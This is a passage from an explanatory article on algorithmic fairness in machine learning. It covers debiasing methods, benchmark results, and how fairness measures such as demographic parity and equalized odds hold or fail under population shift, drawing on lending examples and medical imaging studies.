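| Group a, rejected | 20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 30 |
| Group b, hired | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 20 |
| Group b, rejected | 30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 20 |

The recorded hiring rates are 67% for group a and 25% for group b, and weighting brings both to 50%. The training program multiplies the penalty for each mistake by the record's weight, so misjudging someone hired from group b is now penalized nearly three times as heavily as misjudging someone hired from group a. Any type of model that accepts weights can use the weighted records.

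The equality holds exactly, but only for the weighted training records. Holistic AI, a company that offers the method in its software toolkit, goes further and writes in its documentation that the procedure "ensures that the learned model is free from discrimination". Two extreme cases show why it can't ensure that. If the features revealed nothing except a person's group, an unweighted model would select everyone in group a and nobody in group b, and the weights would remove the basis for doing so. But suppose everyone the employer hired had a referral from a current employee and nobody it rejected did. A model would then select people with referrals whatever the weights, because that rule classifies every training record correctly, and the selection rates would still be 67% and 25%.

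Real data fall somewhere in between, so the developer has to train the model and measure the result. The effect on accuracy is also hard to predict. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that methods applied before training often lack strong guarantees about accuracy.

### Training under a constraint

Constrained training puts the fairness requirement into the problem that the training program solves:

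minimize the average loss, subject to gap ≤ r

The loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and r is the largest gap the developer will tolerate. For equalized odds, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) applies r to the larger of the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates. With r = 0.05, true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.76 are within the limit, but false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.13 are not, so a model with these rates would fail.

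A common way to solve such a problem is to penalize the gap. The program trains a model, measures its gap, raises the penalty if the gap is above r, and trains again. Exponentiated gradient reduction, a well-known method of this kind, took about ten times as long as ordinary training in Cruz and Hardt's tests. A faster alternative is to keep the penalty fixed and accept whatever gap results. Adversarial training uses a second model, the adversary, to predict people's group from the first model's predictions, and penalizes the first model whenever the adversary is right.

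If the program finds a solution, the resulting model has a gap below r on the training records. The gap among other people from the source population may be larger, especially if a group is small. Suppose the files contain 100 good borrowers from group b and a model approves 80 of them. Even if the developer had chosen the model before seeing these files, its true positive rate for group b in the source population could plausibly be from 72% to 88%. With so few people, meeting a tolerance of 2 percentage points on the records is weak evidence that the gap in the population is that small. With 10,000 good borrowers from the group and the same approval rate, the plausible range would be about 79% to 81%.

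### Adjusting the outputs

The method Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016 leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts how the lender turns scores into decisions. To set it up, the lender needs each past borrower's score, group and outcome. After that, it needs only each new applicant's score and group. Decisions are still based partly on group membership, which discrimination law may forbid.

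Suppose each group has 100 people who would repay and 100 who would default. The table shows how many score above each of three cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Group a, would repay | Group a, would default | Group b, would repay | Group b, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | 10 | 65 | 10 |
| 50 | 95 | 30 | 80 | 20 |
| 40 | 98 | 50 | 90 | 45 |

With a cutoff of 60 for everyone, the true positive rates are 90% for group a and 65% for group b. A lender that wants only equal opportunity can lower group b's cutoff to 40, so that 90% of good borrowers in each group get a loan. This raises group b's false positive rate from 10% to 45%, while group a's stays at 10%.

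Equalized odds requires a pair of rates that both groups can reach. A cutoff of 50 gives group b a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. No cutoff gives group a the same pair, because the score is more accurate for group a, so the lender has to make its decisions about group a worse. It can keep the cutoff of 60 there but pick a quarter of the group's applicants at random and toss a coin for each of them instead of looking at the score:

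true positive rate = 3/4 × 90% + 1/4 × 50% = 80%

false positive rate = 3/4 × 10% + 1/4 × 50% = 20%

Compared with the single cutoff of 60, 15 more good borrowers in group b get loans and 10 fewer in group a do, so the equality comes partly from making group a worse off. Ten more defaulters in each group also get loans. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a lender that bears the cost of predicting badly for one group has a reason to collect better information about it. In this example, though, some good borrowers in group a also lose out.

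They also proved that the adjusted rule is nearly as good as any rule satisfying equalized odds can be, provided the lender's score is close to the best score anyone could compute from the same features. If the two scores' true and false positive rates differ by at most d at every cutoff in each group, the adjusted rule's expected loss is at most 2√2 × d above the lowest that equalized odds allows. For d = 0.01, that is about 0.03 on a scale where every wrong decision counts as a loss of 1.

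The quarter and the coin come from the counts in the table, so if a lender's counts are slightly off, its rates will be slightly unequal.

### Hiding the group in the features

A fair representation is a new set of features from which it is hard to recover a person's group. An encoder converts the original features into a list of numbers, and another part of the system makes predictions from that list. An adversary usually tries to guess the group from the same numbers, and training adjusts the encoder until the guesses are poor while the predictions stay useful. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) classes this as a way of modifying data, since developers can train any model on the new features.

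*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions. In the usual version, the new features have the same distribution in every group. Anything a model computes from them then also has the same distribution in every group, so its decisions satisfy demographic parity. In the other version, the distributions match only among people with the same outcome, so by the same reasoning the decisions satisfy equalized odds.

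Demographic parity makes some errors unavoidable when base rates differ. Parikh and colleagues cite a known result that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. If the employer's old decisions count as the correct answers, the base rates are 67% and 25%, so the error rates must total at least 42 percentage points, for example 21 in each group.

The team tested both versions on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They first removed half of the positive examples from one group, usually the one with the lower base rate, to make the base rates differ more. The results for one dataset, known as Dutch, were:

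| | Ordinary model | Same distribution overall | Same distribution within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Quality of predictions (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Ease of guessing the group (same scale) | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Both versions did what they were designed to do in this case, but the usual one, which matches the distributions overall, did so by making the equalized odds gap six times as large. Across the seven tasks, it widened that gap in four and narrowed it in three, including both X-ray tasks.

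None of the methods removed all information about the group. On the X-rays, separate models trained to guess a patient's sex scored 0.98 with the ordinary features and at least 0.60 with the debiased ones. Some of the remaining information may be impossible to remove without also losing information about the disease. If a disease is more common in one group, even a representation that records only signs of the disease will carry some information about the group.

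### When hiding the group can help

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ask what a fair representation can achieve in a field like medicine, where accuracy for each group matters more than equality between groups. Their paper for the ICLR 2025 machine-learning conference, *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, begins with three causes of bias in a dataset, using chest X-rays of men and women as an example. A prevalence disparity is a difference in the groups' base rates of disease. In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different in each group, perhaps because doctors diagnose one group later. In an annotation disparity, doctors label the same condition differently depending on the group.

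In each case, a model predicts the recorded label better from the signs of disease and the patient's sex than from the signs of disease alone. The researchers call a dataset unbiased when adding the patient's sex doesn't improve the prediction.

They then define two properties that a fair representation ought to have. It is effective if it removes information about the group that an ordinary model would have used. It is harmless if it keeps everything in the image that helps predict the label. The proof that it can't have both properties when source and target are the same is short:

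1. A well-trained ordinary model uses information about the group only if that information helps predict the labels in the training data.
2. An effective representation therefore requires training data in which the information helps.
3. A harmless representation discards that information at no cost, which requires test data in which it doesn't help.
4. If the training and test data come from the same population, the information can't both help and not help.

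The argument assumes that the features divide into signs of disease and signs of the group, and that the ordinary model has enough data and training to ignore irrelevant information. The argument does not show how large the loss of accuracy will be.

In the proof, "harm" means a worse prediction of the recorded label, so if doctors often missed a disease in women, a model that detected the cases they missed would score lower. The proof therefore shows that accuracy on held-out data from the source population can't reveal any benefit fair representations might have, not that they lead to worse diagnoses.

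Fair representations could help when the training data are biased but the target population is not. Jones and colleagues hypothesize that whether they help in this case depends on the type of bias in the training data and on how easily the original features reveal the group.

The researchers tested these ideas on five collections of medical images (chest X-rays, skin photographs and scans of the back of the eye). Pairing each collection with the available traits, such as age, sex or skin type, gave 11 combinations. They treated the original images as unbiased and made three damaged copies, each time altering the data for half of the sick patients in one group. The first copy blurred these patients' images, the second left them out, and the third labeled them healthy. The experiment took 660 training runs.

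When both training and test data came from the original images, the fair representation did not do noticeably better than ordinary training for either group in any of the 11 combinations. When the training data were damaged and the test data were not, it raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group only where the damage was blurring and the group was easy to detect from the images. It had little or no advantage when the damage consisted of labeling sick patients healthy or leaving them out. Where the group was hard to detect, it made predictions substantially worse for both groups, perhaps because the signs of disease and group membership were then hard to separate.

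These results fit both hypotheses, but the researchers created the bias themselves, and real bias is messier. The researchers point out that a more realistic test is hard to arrange because it would need biased training data and unbiased test data, and a developer who had unbiased data could train on it instead.

### What the benchmarks find

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared eight debiasing methods on income, COMPAS and credit records. They randomly split each dataset into 80% for training and 20% for testing, repeated this three times, and averaged the results over four types of model. The table gives some of their results for men and women in the income data.

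| Method | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.181 | 0.096 | 0.849 |
| Weakening correlations with sex in the data | 0.133 | 0.028 | 0.845 |
| Adversarial training | 0.048 | 0.218 | 0.841 |
| Equalizing error rates afterwards | 0.105 | 0.037 | 0.826 |
| Changing decisions near the cutoff | 0.036 | 0.157 | 0.776 |
| Average of all eight methods | 0.108 | 0.093 | 0.834 |

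On average, the methods cut the gap in selection rates by 40% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The average gap in true positive rates barely changed, because some methods narrowed it and others widened it. Adversarial training came close to demographic parity but more than doubled the gap in true positive rates. On COMPAS, it widened both gaps between men and women. Even the method designed to equalize error rates left a gap of 0.037 in true positive rates on the income data.

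Such a table can't rank the methods, since each stops at a different gap and a smaller gap usually means lower accuracy. Cruz and Hardt therefore compared methods at the same allowed gap. They trained 11,000 models on census, income and medical-spending records. For each dataset they took the model with the most accurate underlying score, whatever method had produced it, and adjusted its cutoffs to reach each level of the equalized odds gap. The adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level.

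Hardt co-invented the winning method, but there is also a theoretical reason to expect the result. Modern models for tabular data probably produce scores close to the best possible, and the 2016 proof shows that adjusting such a score is close to optimal. Cruz and Hardt didn't run tests on images or text.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested debiasing methods on images, using seven datasets and more than 10,000 hours of GPU time. They found that many methods don't reliably beat an ordinary model with carefully chosen training settings. The results for GapReg, which adds a penalty for the gap during training, were typical. On a collection of celebrity photographs, it raised the equalized odds score from 82 to 94 out of 100, while accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.6%. On five of the seven datasets, it predicted less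 well than the ordinary model for both groups.

The most dependable improvement came from randomly distorting the training images to make them more varied, a technique nobody designed for fairness. Tan and colleagues recommend it, and neither group did worse on any of the seven datasets. In their figures, however, the accuracy gap between groups widened on five of the seven, usually because the better-off group gained more.

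The same study gives a reason to be cautious about held-out results. Tan and colleagues chose each model by its performance on one held-out sample, then checked it on another from the same dataset. They sorted the results by whether both groups gained, both lost, or one gained while the other lost. For GapReg, the two samples gave results in the same category on only two of the seven datasets.

How a developer draws the held-out sample also affects the results. Some earlier studies reported good results when large language models, the systems behind chatbots, made predictions from tabular records. Li and colleagues noticed that those studies used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. They tested the same eight language-model methods on both a balanced sample and an ordinary random sample of the same income data. Averaged over the eight methods, the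 gap in selection rates was 138% larger on the random sample.

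## Why a fair model can become unfair when the population changes

A different mix of people alone changed the gaps that Li and colleagues measured. The same problem can occur in a system in use when its population changes, depending on what changes and which measure of fairness the developer chose.

### Two changes in one group

Suppose a lender's classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, and half of the applicants in each group would repay. The classifier approves 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of each group. It satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision at once, which is possible because the base rates match.

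Then a large employer closes in the region where most of group b lives, and the share of group b's applicants who would repay falls to 0.25. Assume that the good borrowers in group b have the same kinds of files as good borrowers had before, and likewise for the bad borrowers. The classifier then still approves 80% of the good borrowers and 20% of the bad ones, so it approves 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35% of group b overall. Equalized odds still holds, but the impact ratio is now 0.70, below the four-fifths threshold.

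A change in the mix of borrowers within a group can break equalized odds. Suppose the classifier approves 90% of good borrowers in group b who have long credit histories and 50% of those who have short ones. At first 75% of these borrowers have long histories, so the true positive rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. Later more newcomers apply and only 25% have long histories, so the rate falls to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. The classifier still approves each type at the same rate, but a good borrower in group b now has a worse chance of a loan than one in group a.

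The table gives the results for group b. Group a stays at the starting values throughout.

| Group b | At the start | Base rate falls | Mix of good borrowers changes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
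| Precision | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

### Which measures survive which changes

The general rule behind these examples is a set of conditional independences. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) collects them from earlier work. X, Y and G again stand for the features, the outcome and the group, and S is the population a person comes from, source or target. "X is independent of S given G" means that once you know a person's group, knowing their population tells you nothing more about their features.

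- The demographic parity gap stays the same if X is independent of S given G.
- The equalized odds gap stays the same if X is independent of S given both Y and G.
- The error rate among people with any particular set of features stays the same if Y is independent of S given X.

The first two follow because a fixed classifier bases its decisions on features. If the features of group b have the same distribution in both populations, the classifier approves the same share of group b in each. The same is true of group b's good borrowers if their features have the same distribution. The third condition concerns accuracy and doesn't ensure that either fairness measure stays the same.

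| What stays the same | Example | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features within each group | The same people apply, but higher interest rates make more of them default | Unchanged | Can change |
| Features among people with the same outcome and group | Group b's base rate falls | Can change | Unchanged |
| Chance of repayment for people with the same features | Different people apply | Can change | Can change |
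| Features and outcomes within each group | More of group b apply, but they are otherwise like the earlier applicants | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since two changes can cancel out by chance. Only the last row, where just the group sizes change, protects both measures. Schrouff and colleagues note that this is the main case in which debiasing on the source population provably carries over.

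Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, worked out the second row in detail. They proved that equalized odds survives any change of base rates within groups, provided that the features of people with a given outcome and group keep the same distribution. Demographic parity usually doesn't survive, because

selection rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

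where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Each point off the base rate therefore takes TPR − FPR points off the selection rate, which is 0.6 in the loan example. If parity holds before the change, it holds afterwards only if

change in a's base rate × (TPR − FPR in a) = change in b's base rate × (TPR − FPR in b)

A classifier that approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate always meets this condition, and any other classifier meets it only when the changes happen to match. Approval rates can diverge even if both base rates change in the same proportion. Suppose group a has a base rate of 0.5, and the lender approves 80% of its good borrowers and 20% of its bad ones. Group b has a base rate of 0.4, and the lender approves 80% of its good borrowers and 30% of its bad ones. The lender then approves half of each group. If both base rates halve, it approves 35% of group a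 and 40% of group b.

Asiaee and Aryan also show that precision changes with the base rate. The odds that an approved applicant repays equal the odds for the whole group multiplied by TPR/FPR. In the loan example, group b's repayment odds fall from 1 to 1/3, so the odds for its approved applicants fall from 4 to 4/3, which is a precision of 0.57. Precision stays equal across the groups only if the odds change by the same factor in both.

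Calibrated scores have the same weakness. Kina and Petersen (2026) point out in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that calibration ties the average score to the base rate, so someone has to recalibrate the model when that rate changes. After the employer closes, a score of 0.8 in group b should become 0.57.

Parikh and colleagues tested these predictions on the two kinds of fair representation described earlier. They trained models on data in which both groups had the same base rate, then tested them on data with increasingly unequal base rates. For models that matched the groups' features within each outcome, the equalized odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03, but the demographic parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32. For models that matched the features overall, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19.

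The team again created the unequal base rates by deleting positive examples, so the remaining ones had the same kinds of features as before and the condition for equalized odds held by design. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but can't show how often real changes take this form. Asiaee and Aryan consider the assumption most plausible when the underlying risk changes but the link between features and outcomes doesn't. However, even a change in risk can alter the mix of cases. If a clinic finds more disease in one group because it starts screening healthy-looking people, the new cases will tend to be milder and harder to detect, so both the base rate and the true positive rate will change.

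### A bad population for almost every classifier

The examples so far concern particular changes. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, asked whether any classifier can stay fair whatever the change, and proved that for demographic parity only the trivial ones can. Take any classifier that gives each person a fixed decision and doesn't give everyone the same one. There is a population in which its demographic parity gap is 1, the largest possible:

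1. The classifier approves somebody and refuses somebody, because it doesn't treat everyone the same.
2. If those two people belong to different groups, keep them. If both belong to group a, pick anyone from group b. The classifier either approves or refuses this person, so pair them with the member of group a who gets the opposite decision. If both belong to group b, do the same with someone from group a.
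3. There is now an approved person in one group and a refused person in the other. Let half of the target population be people like the first and half be people like the second. The selection rates are 100% and 0%.

A lottery avoids this problem because it doesn't give anyone a fixed decision, but a lender that uses chance only partly still has it. If the classifier approves some people with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.3, the same steps lead to a gap of at least 0.3, which is half the difference between those probabilities.

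For each classifier, the proof finds one population in which the classifier is unfair. It doesn't show that the classifier is unfair in most populations, or in any real one. The same method can also produce a population with no gap between the groups, by choosing only approved people from both or only refused people from both. This fails only if the classifier approves everyone in one group and no one in the other. The theorem therefore supports the claim that no method can guarantee fairness in every population, but not the claim that every system is unfair wherever it is used.

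Lechner and colleagues explain that the successful results on fair representations assume the designer has access to the population on which someone will later measure fairness. University applicants, for example, differ between universities, programs and years, so no representation fixed in advance can guarantee parity for all of them. Lechner and colleagues were arguing against the hope of the researchers who first proposed fair representations, that a data curator could clean a dataset once and "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier".

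One of the paper's examples is less convincing. In it, a training set has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch has 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. This change in proportions alone doesn't break parity, because a selection rate is the share of each group that is selected. Parity fails only if the branch's applicants also differ from the people in the training set who belong to the same group.

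*Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2022) also requires that the representation still be good enough to model the task. The parity proof requires much less, since it applies to any classifier that treats two people differently.

### Equalized odds and its exceptions

For equalized odds, Lechner and colleagues fix the correct answer for every person and let only the mix of people change. They measure unfairness by averaging the gaps between groups in false negative and false positive rates. For nearly every classifier, some population makes this average at least 0.5. An average of 0.5 would result, for example, if one error rate were 0% in one group and 100% in the other, while the other error rate was the same in both.

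The result has three exceptions. A classifier has the same error rates in both groups if it gives everyone the same decision, is always right, or is always wrong.

Any other classifier must give different decisions to some people who have the same correct answer, for example by approving some good borrowers and refusing others. If an approved type exists in one group and a refused type in the other, then in a population made up of those two types, the first group has a false negative rate of 0 and the second has a rate of 1. The lender with two types of good borrowers has a milder version of this problem, because its classifier approves 90% of one type and 50% of the other.

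In one case of the proof, group a contains no possible good borrowers, so it has no false negative rate to compare with group b's. Lechner and colleagues count the missing rate as zero by convention, which produces a gap that another researcher might call undefined. The case matters little in practice, since real groups contain people with both outcomes.

Their main theorem concerns a representation that developers use for two tasks, such as predicting who will repay a mortgage and who will repay a credit card. The same people apply for both, so there is no shift in features. If the groups' base rates differ on at least one task, no representation can do all of the following:

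- make every possible classifier built on it satisfy equalized odds for the first task
- make every possible classifier built on it satisfy equalized odds for the second task
- allow a perfectly accurate classifier for each task.

If the representation allows a perfect mortgage classifier, a lender could also use that classifier for credit cards. It would then have to satisfy equalized odds for credit cards too, and the perfect credit card classifier would have to satisfy equalized odds for mortgages. The proof shows that both classifiers can meet these requirements only if each task has equal base rates across groups.

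The theorem's statement omits one exception. If the second task is the exact opposite of the first, such as predicting default instead of repayment, a representation that records only the correct answer meets all three conditions. Any classifier that uses this representation is always right, is always wrong or gives everyone the same answer, so it satisfies equalized odds on both tasks. The exception is trivial because the answer to one task also determines the answer to the other.

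The theorem's requirements are also demanding. The representation must protect people from a lender who deliberately picks the most unfair classifier available, and it must allow perfect accuracy, which real data rarely do. The theorem does not cover a developer who trains a separate classifier for each task using outcomes from that task.

All of these impossibility results apply to settings where the population can change without limit or a hostile user can choose the classifier. Guarantees become possible once the change in population is limited.

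### Two medical systems outside their source population

Schrouff and colleagues tested medical models under real population changes. Their first model identifies skin conditions from photographs and basic patient information. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a US service that diagnoses patients remotely, and counted it as correct when the right condition was among its top three guesses. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on held-out US cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

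To find out why, the team compared the two populations one part at a time. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44, compared with 40 in the United States. Among patients of the same age and sex, three conditions differed significantly in frequency between the two countries. The photographs also differed for patients of the same age, sex and condition. For older women with one type of skin growth, for example, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States. None of the requirements for keeping a gap unchanged was met.

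The second model predicts which intensive care patients will stay longer than three days. All the patients came from one hospital system, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The source population was 17,641 patients in its general medical, surgical and trauma units, and the target was 10,442 patients in its two heart units. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 point to 2.7 points.

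Patients aged 45 to 64 were among those the model served worst in the general units but among those it served best in the heart units. The size of the gap between age groups does not show this change, because it was about 7 points in both populations.

This reversal may help explain what happened when the team tried to debias the model by adjusting its outputs to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units.

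| Gap between age groups | General units, before | General units, after | Heart units, before | Heart units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | about 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy | 7 points | 0.8 points | about 7 points | 11.4 points |

The correction worked almost perfectly on the source population but tripled the equalized odds gap on the target. If a correction favors a group because the model serves it badly in one population, it will add to that group's advantage in a population where the model already serves it well. Adjusting for demographic parity had a smaller effect. It removed the gap in the general units but left a gap of 0.078 in the heart units, slightly larger than before.

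These results come from one adjustment method and one pair of populations, and the target population, heart patients, is unusually different from the source. They still show that debiasing a model on the source population can make it less fair on the target. A hospital with only the source results would have had good reason to think the adjusted model was fairer.

### Chest X-ray models at other hospitals

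Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger experiment to test whether the models that are fairest on the population they were trained on are also the fairest on other populations. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, they trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using six training methods with many different settings. The models covered four diagnostic tasks, with groups defined by age, race, sex, or sex and race together. The team then tested the models on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

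Debiasing worked well when models were tested on the same population they were trained on. Without debiasing, the rate at which models missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several debiasing methods closed this gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

For each combination of task and group, the researchers calculated the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere. A correlation of 1 would mean that the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere, and a negative correlation would mean that they tended to be the least fair elsewhere. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age groups, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and groups defined by sex and race. Of the 16 combinations, five had negative correlations and three had positive ones below 0.5. Overall accuracy, however,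 carried over well in every combination.

In the remaining eight combinations, a model's fairness where it was trained was a reasonable guide to its fairness elsewhere. The correlations compare models with one another, so they don't measure the size of the gaps at the new hospitals. But they show that a developer can't assume the fairest model in the original setting is the right one to use elsewhere.

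Yang and colleagues also give a simple way to trace where a new gap comes from:

gap in target = gap in source + change for group 1 − change for group 2

The equation is true by definition, but it shows that a shift can harm both groups without changing the gap if it harms them equally. The researchers applied it to a model trained in California to recognize X-rays with no sign of disease. A false positive here is a sick patient whom the model labels healthy. The gap between women and men in false positive rates was about 0.1 points in California and 3.2 points in Boston. The rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, so almost all of the new gap came from the unequal effect of the move.

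The most disputed finding concerns how to choose a model when only the source data are available. Across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and group, models whose internal features revealed the least about patients' demographic groups had smaller gaps on average than models chosen for having the smallest gap on the source data. Adversarial training, which removes such information, did best among the six methods. The paper reports extremely small p-values for these comparisons, but they appear to come from tests on 1,000 resampled averages. Researchers can generate as many resampled averages as they like, so the p-values are a poor guide to how dependable the advantage is.

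Kina and Petersen offer an explanation of why information about group membership could do harm when a model is moved to a new population. Ordinary training calibrates a model to each group's base rate in the training data. If the model can recognize a group, it learns to raise or lower its estimates for everyone in that group, and this adjustment is wrong wherever the base rates differ from those in the training data.

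An experiment with chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, demonstrated the effect. In the training images, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, and most other patients didn't. The model scored 0.995 out of 1 on test images where drains and collapsed lungs went together, but 0.23 on images where they didn't, much worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. Recalibrating the model's predictions for patients with and without drains to the same base rate brought both scores to 0.73. The model had evidently learned real signs of the disease but relied on the drain. The test collection had only 100 images. A drain isn't a demographic group, but the same reasoning applies to any group a model can recognize.

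Parikh and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion than Yang and colleagues did. Because some demographic information is also medical information, they recommend keeping the minimum needed for accurate and fair prediction rather than trying to remove all of it. They think earlier studies may have found benefits because the methods removed only some of this information.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the models that did well in the hospital comparison had the least demographic information only relative to the other models trained. A developer cannot tell from either result how much information to remove for a hospital whose patients they have never seen.

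### Ten years in the same hospitals

A model can also stay in the same hospitals while the patients change. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained three models on operations that US veterans' hospitals performed in 2013. The models predict whether a patient will die, return to the hospital or develop pneumonia within 30 days. The researchers then measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The whole dataset covers 1.7 million operations.

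In 2013, all three models were 9 to 12.5 points more accurate for women than for men, and these gaps widened over the following decade. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients. The readmission model's accuracy also fell, but at a similar rate for both groups, so the gap between them stayed stable.

Some gaps narrowed because the model got worse for the group it had served better. The pneumonia model's risk estimates, for example, became less well calibrated for men and stayed about the same for women. A hospital that tracked only the gap between them would have recorded this decline as an improvement.

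Davis and colleagues also tested whether routine maintenance would help. They monitored each model's calibration across all patients and recalibrated the model when its calibration worsened, two to six times per model. This returned the readmission model's accuracy gap between women and men to about its original size, but it only slowed the gap's growth in the mortality model and had no effect on the gap in the pneumonia model. Because 91% of the patients were men, maintenance aimed at the whole population could improve calibration more for men than for women. In the pneumonia model, it widened a calibration gap that had been narrowing.

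None of these models had been debiased, so the study shows how gaps change over time but not how long a correction lasts. The researchers call it exploratory and didn't adjust for the large number of comparisons they made. Even so, the mixed results suggest that fairness doesn't always decline and that retraining doesn't always restore it.

A simulated loan example illustrates why retraining can fail. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 applicants whose income was unrelated to their age. A model trained on this data relied on income and almost ignored age, so it approved older and younger people at similar rates. The researchers then made higher earners younger on average, and made younger people more likely to qualify at the same income. The old model now approved more young people because they earned more, and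 it became less accurate because it still almost ignored age. Retraining for accuracy led the model to count age against older applicants, which made the disparity worse. Retraining for demographic parity lowered accuracy.

### When the system changes its own population

The changes discussed so far come from outside the system. But people also respond to the system, and their responses change the target population. Researchers call a prediction "performative" when using it alters the outcomes or features it is meant to predict.

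In the earlier example, the lender's classifier has rates of 0.8 and 0.2 in both groups, and both groups have a base rate of 0.5. Suppose applicants who would otherwise be refused can get approved by moving debts between accounts shortly before they apply, which improves their files but not their chances of repaying. Half of these applicants in group a learn to do this from friends or paid advisers, but only a tenth of those in group b do.

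| | Both groups, before | Group a, after | Group b, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The impact ratio falls to 0.73 and equalized odds fails, although nobody's ability to repay has changed. The applicants' response changed the features of good and bad borrowers, more in one group than the other, so the condition that preserves equalized odds no longer holds. If applicants had paid off their debts instead, they might really have become more likely to repay. The lender would then have raised the base rates of repayment, more in whichever group could better afford the payments.

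A fairness correction can also change the population itself. When the lender in the earlier example lowered group b's cutoff from 60 to 40, it approved 25 more people who would repay and 35 more who would default. Those 25 gained a record of repayment, and the other 35 a record of default. When they next apply for a loan, group b's files will differ from those the lender used to set the cutoff. Whether the group ends up better or worse off depends on how much each kind of record affects later applications.

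Sometimes people's response to a classifier hides a gap between groups. Suppose that 75% of the good borrowers in group b have short credit histories, and that the classifier approves 50% of good borrowers with short histories and 90% of those with long ones. Group b's true positive rate is then 0.6, against 0.8 in group a. If two thirds of the good borrowers with short histories stop applying because they hear that people like them get refused, half of the remaining good borrowers have long histories and the true positive rate rises to 0.7. The measured gap has halved because many of the people the classifier served worst no longer apply.

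The system can also affect the records used to retrain it. Imagine two neighborhoods with the same amount of crime, where police have recorded 55 arrests in one and 45 in the other. Each week the department sends a patrol to whichever has more arrests on record, and the patrol makes five more. After ten weeks the records show 105 arrests against 45, and a model trained on them would rate the first neighborhood as far more dangerous. Retraining the model more often increases the effect of the department's own patrols on what the model learns.

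New technology can have similar effects without anyone gaming it. Schrouff and colleagues give the example of a new imaging device that produces different pictures and is easier for some groups of patients to access. Introducing it simultaneously changes the images, the mix of patients and the rate of disease among them.

These changes are harder to prepare for than a move to another hospital, because the target population doesn't exist until people start responding to the system, so the developer can't collect data from it in advance. A lender can retrain after each round of responses, and in some cases the model and the population eventually stop changing. The model then fits the population it has produced, but it may still treat the groups unequally.

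## What can be guaranteed when the change is limited

The proofs that no useful classifier stays fair everywhere allow the population to change in any way. Real populations usually change less than that. Most of a lender's applicants this year resemble last year's, and the lender often knows something about the rest, such as how many will come from a new branch. If a developer knows a limit on how much the population will change, they can often calculate a limit on the fairness gap.

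### The simplest limit

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are by the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of cases. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If 30% of a group had short credit histories last year and 35% have them this year, the distance between the two years is at least 0.05.

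This distance limits how much a group's selection rate can change:

1. A fixed classifier approves applicants with certain features and refuses everyone else, so the approved features form a set.
2. A group's selection rate is the probability of that set under the group's feature distribution.
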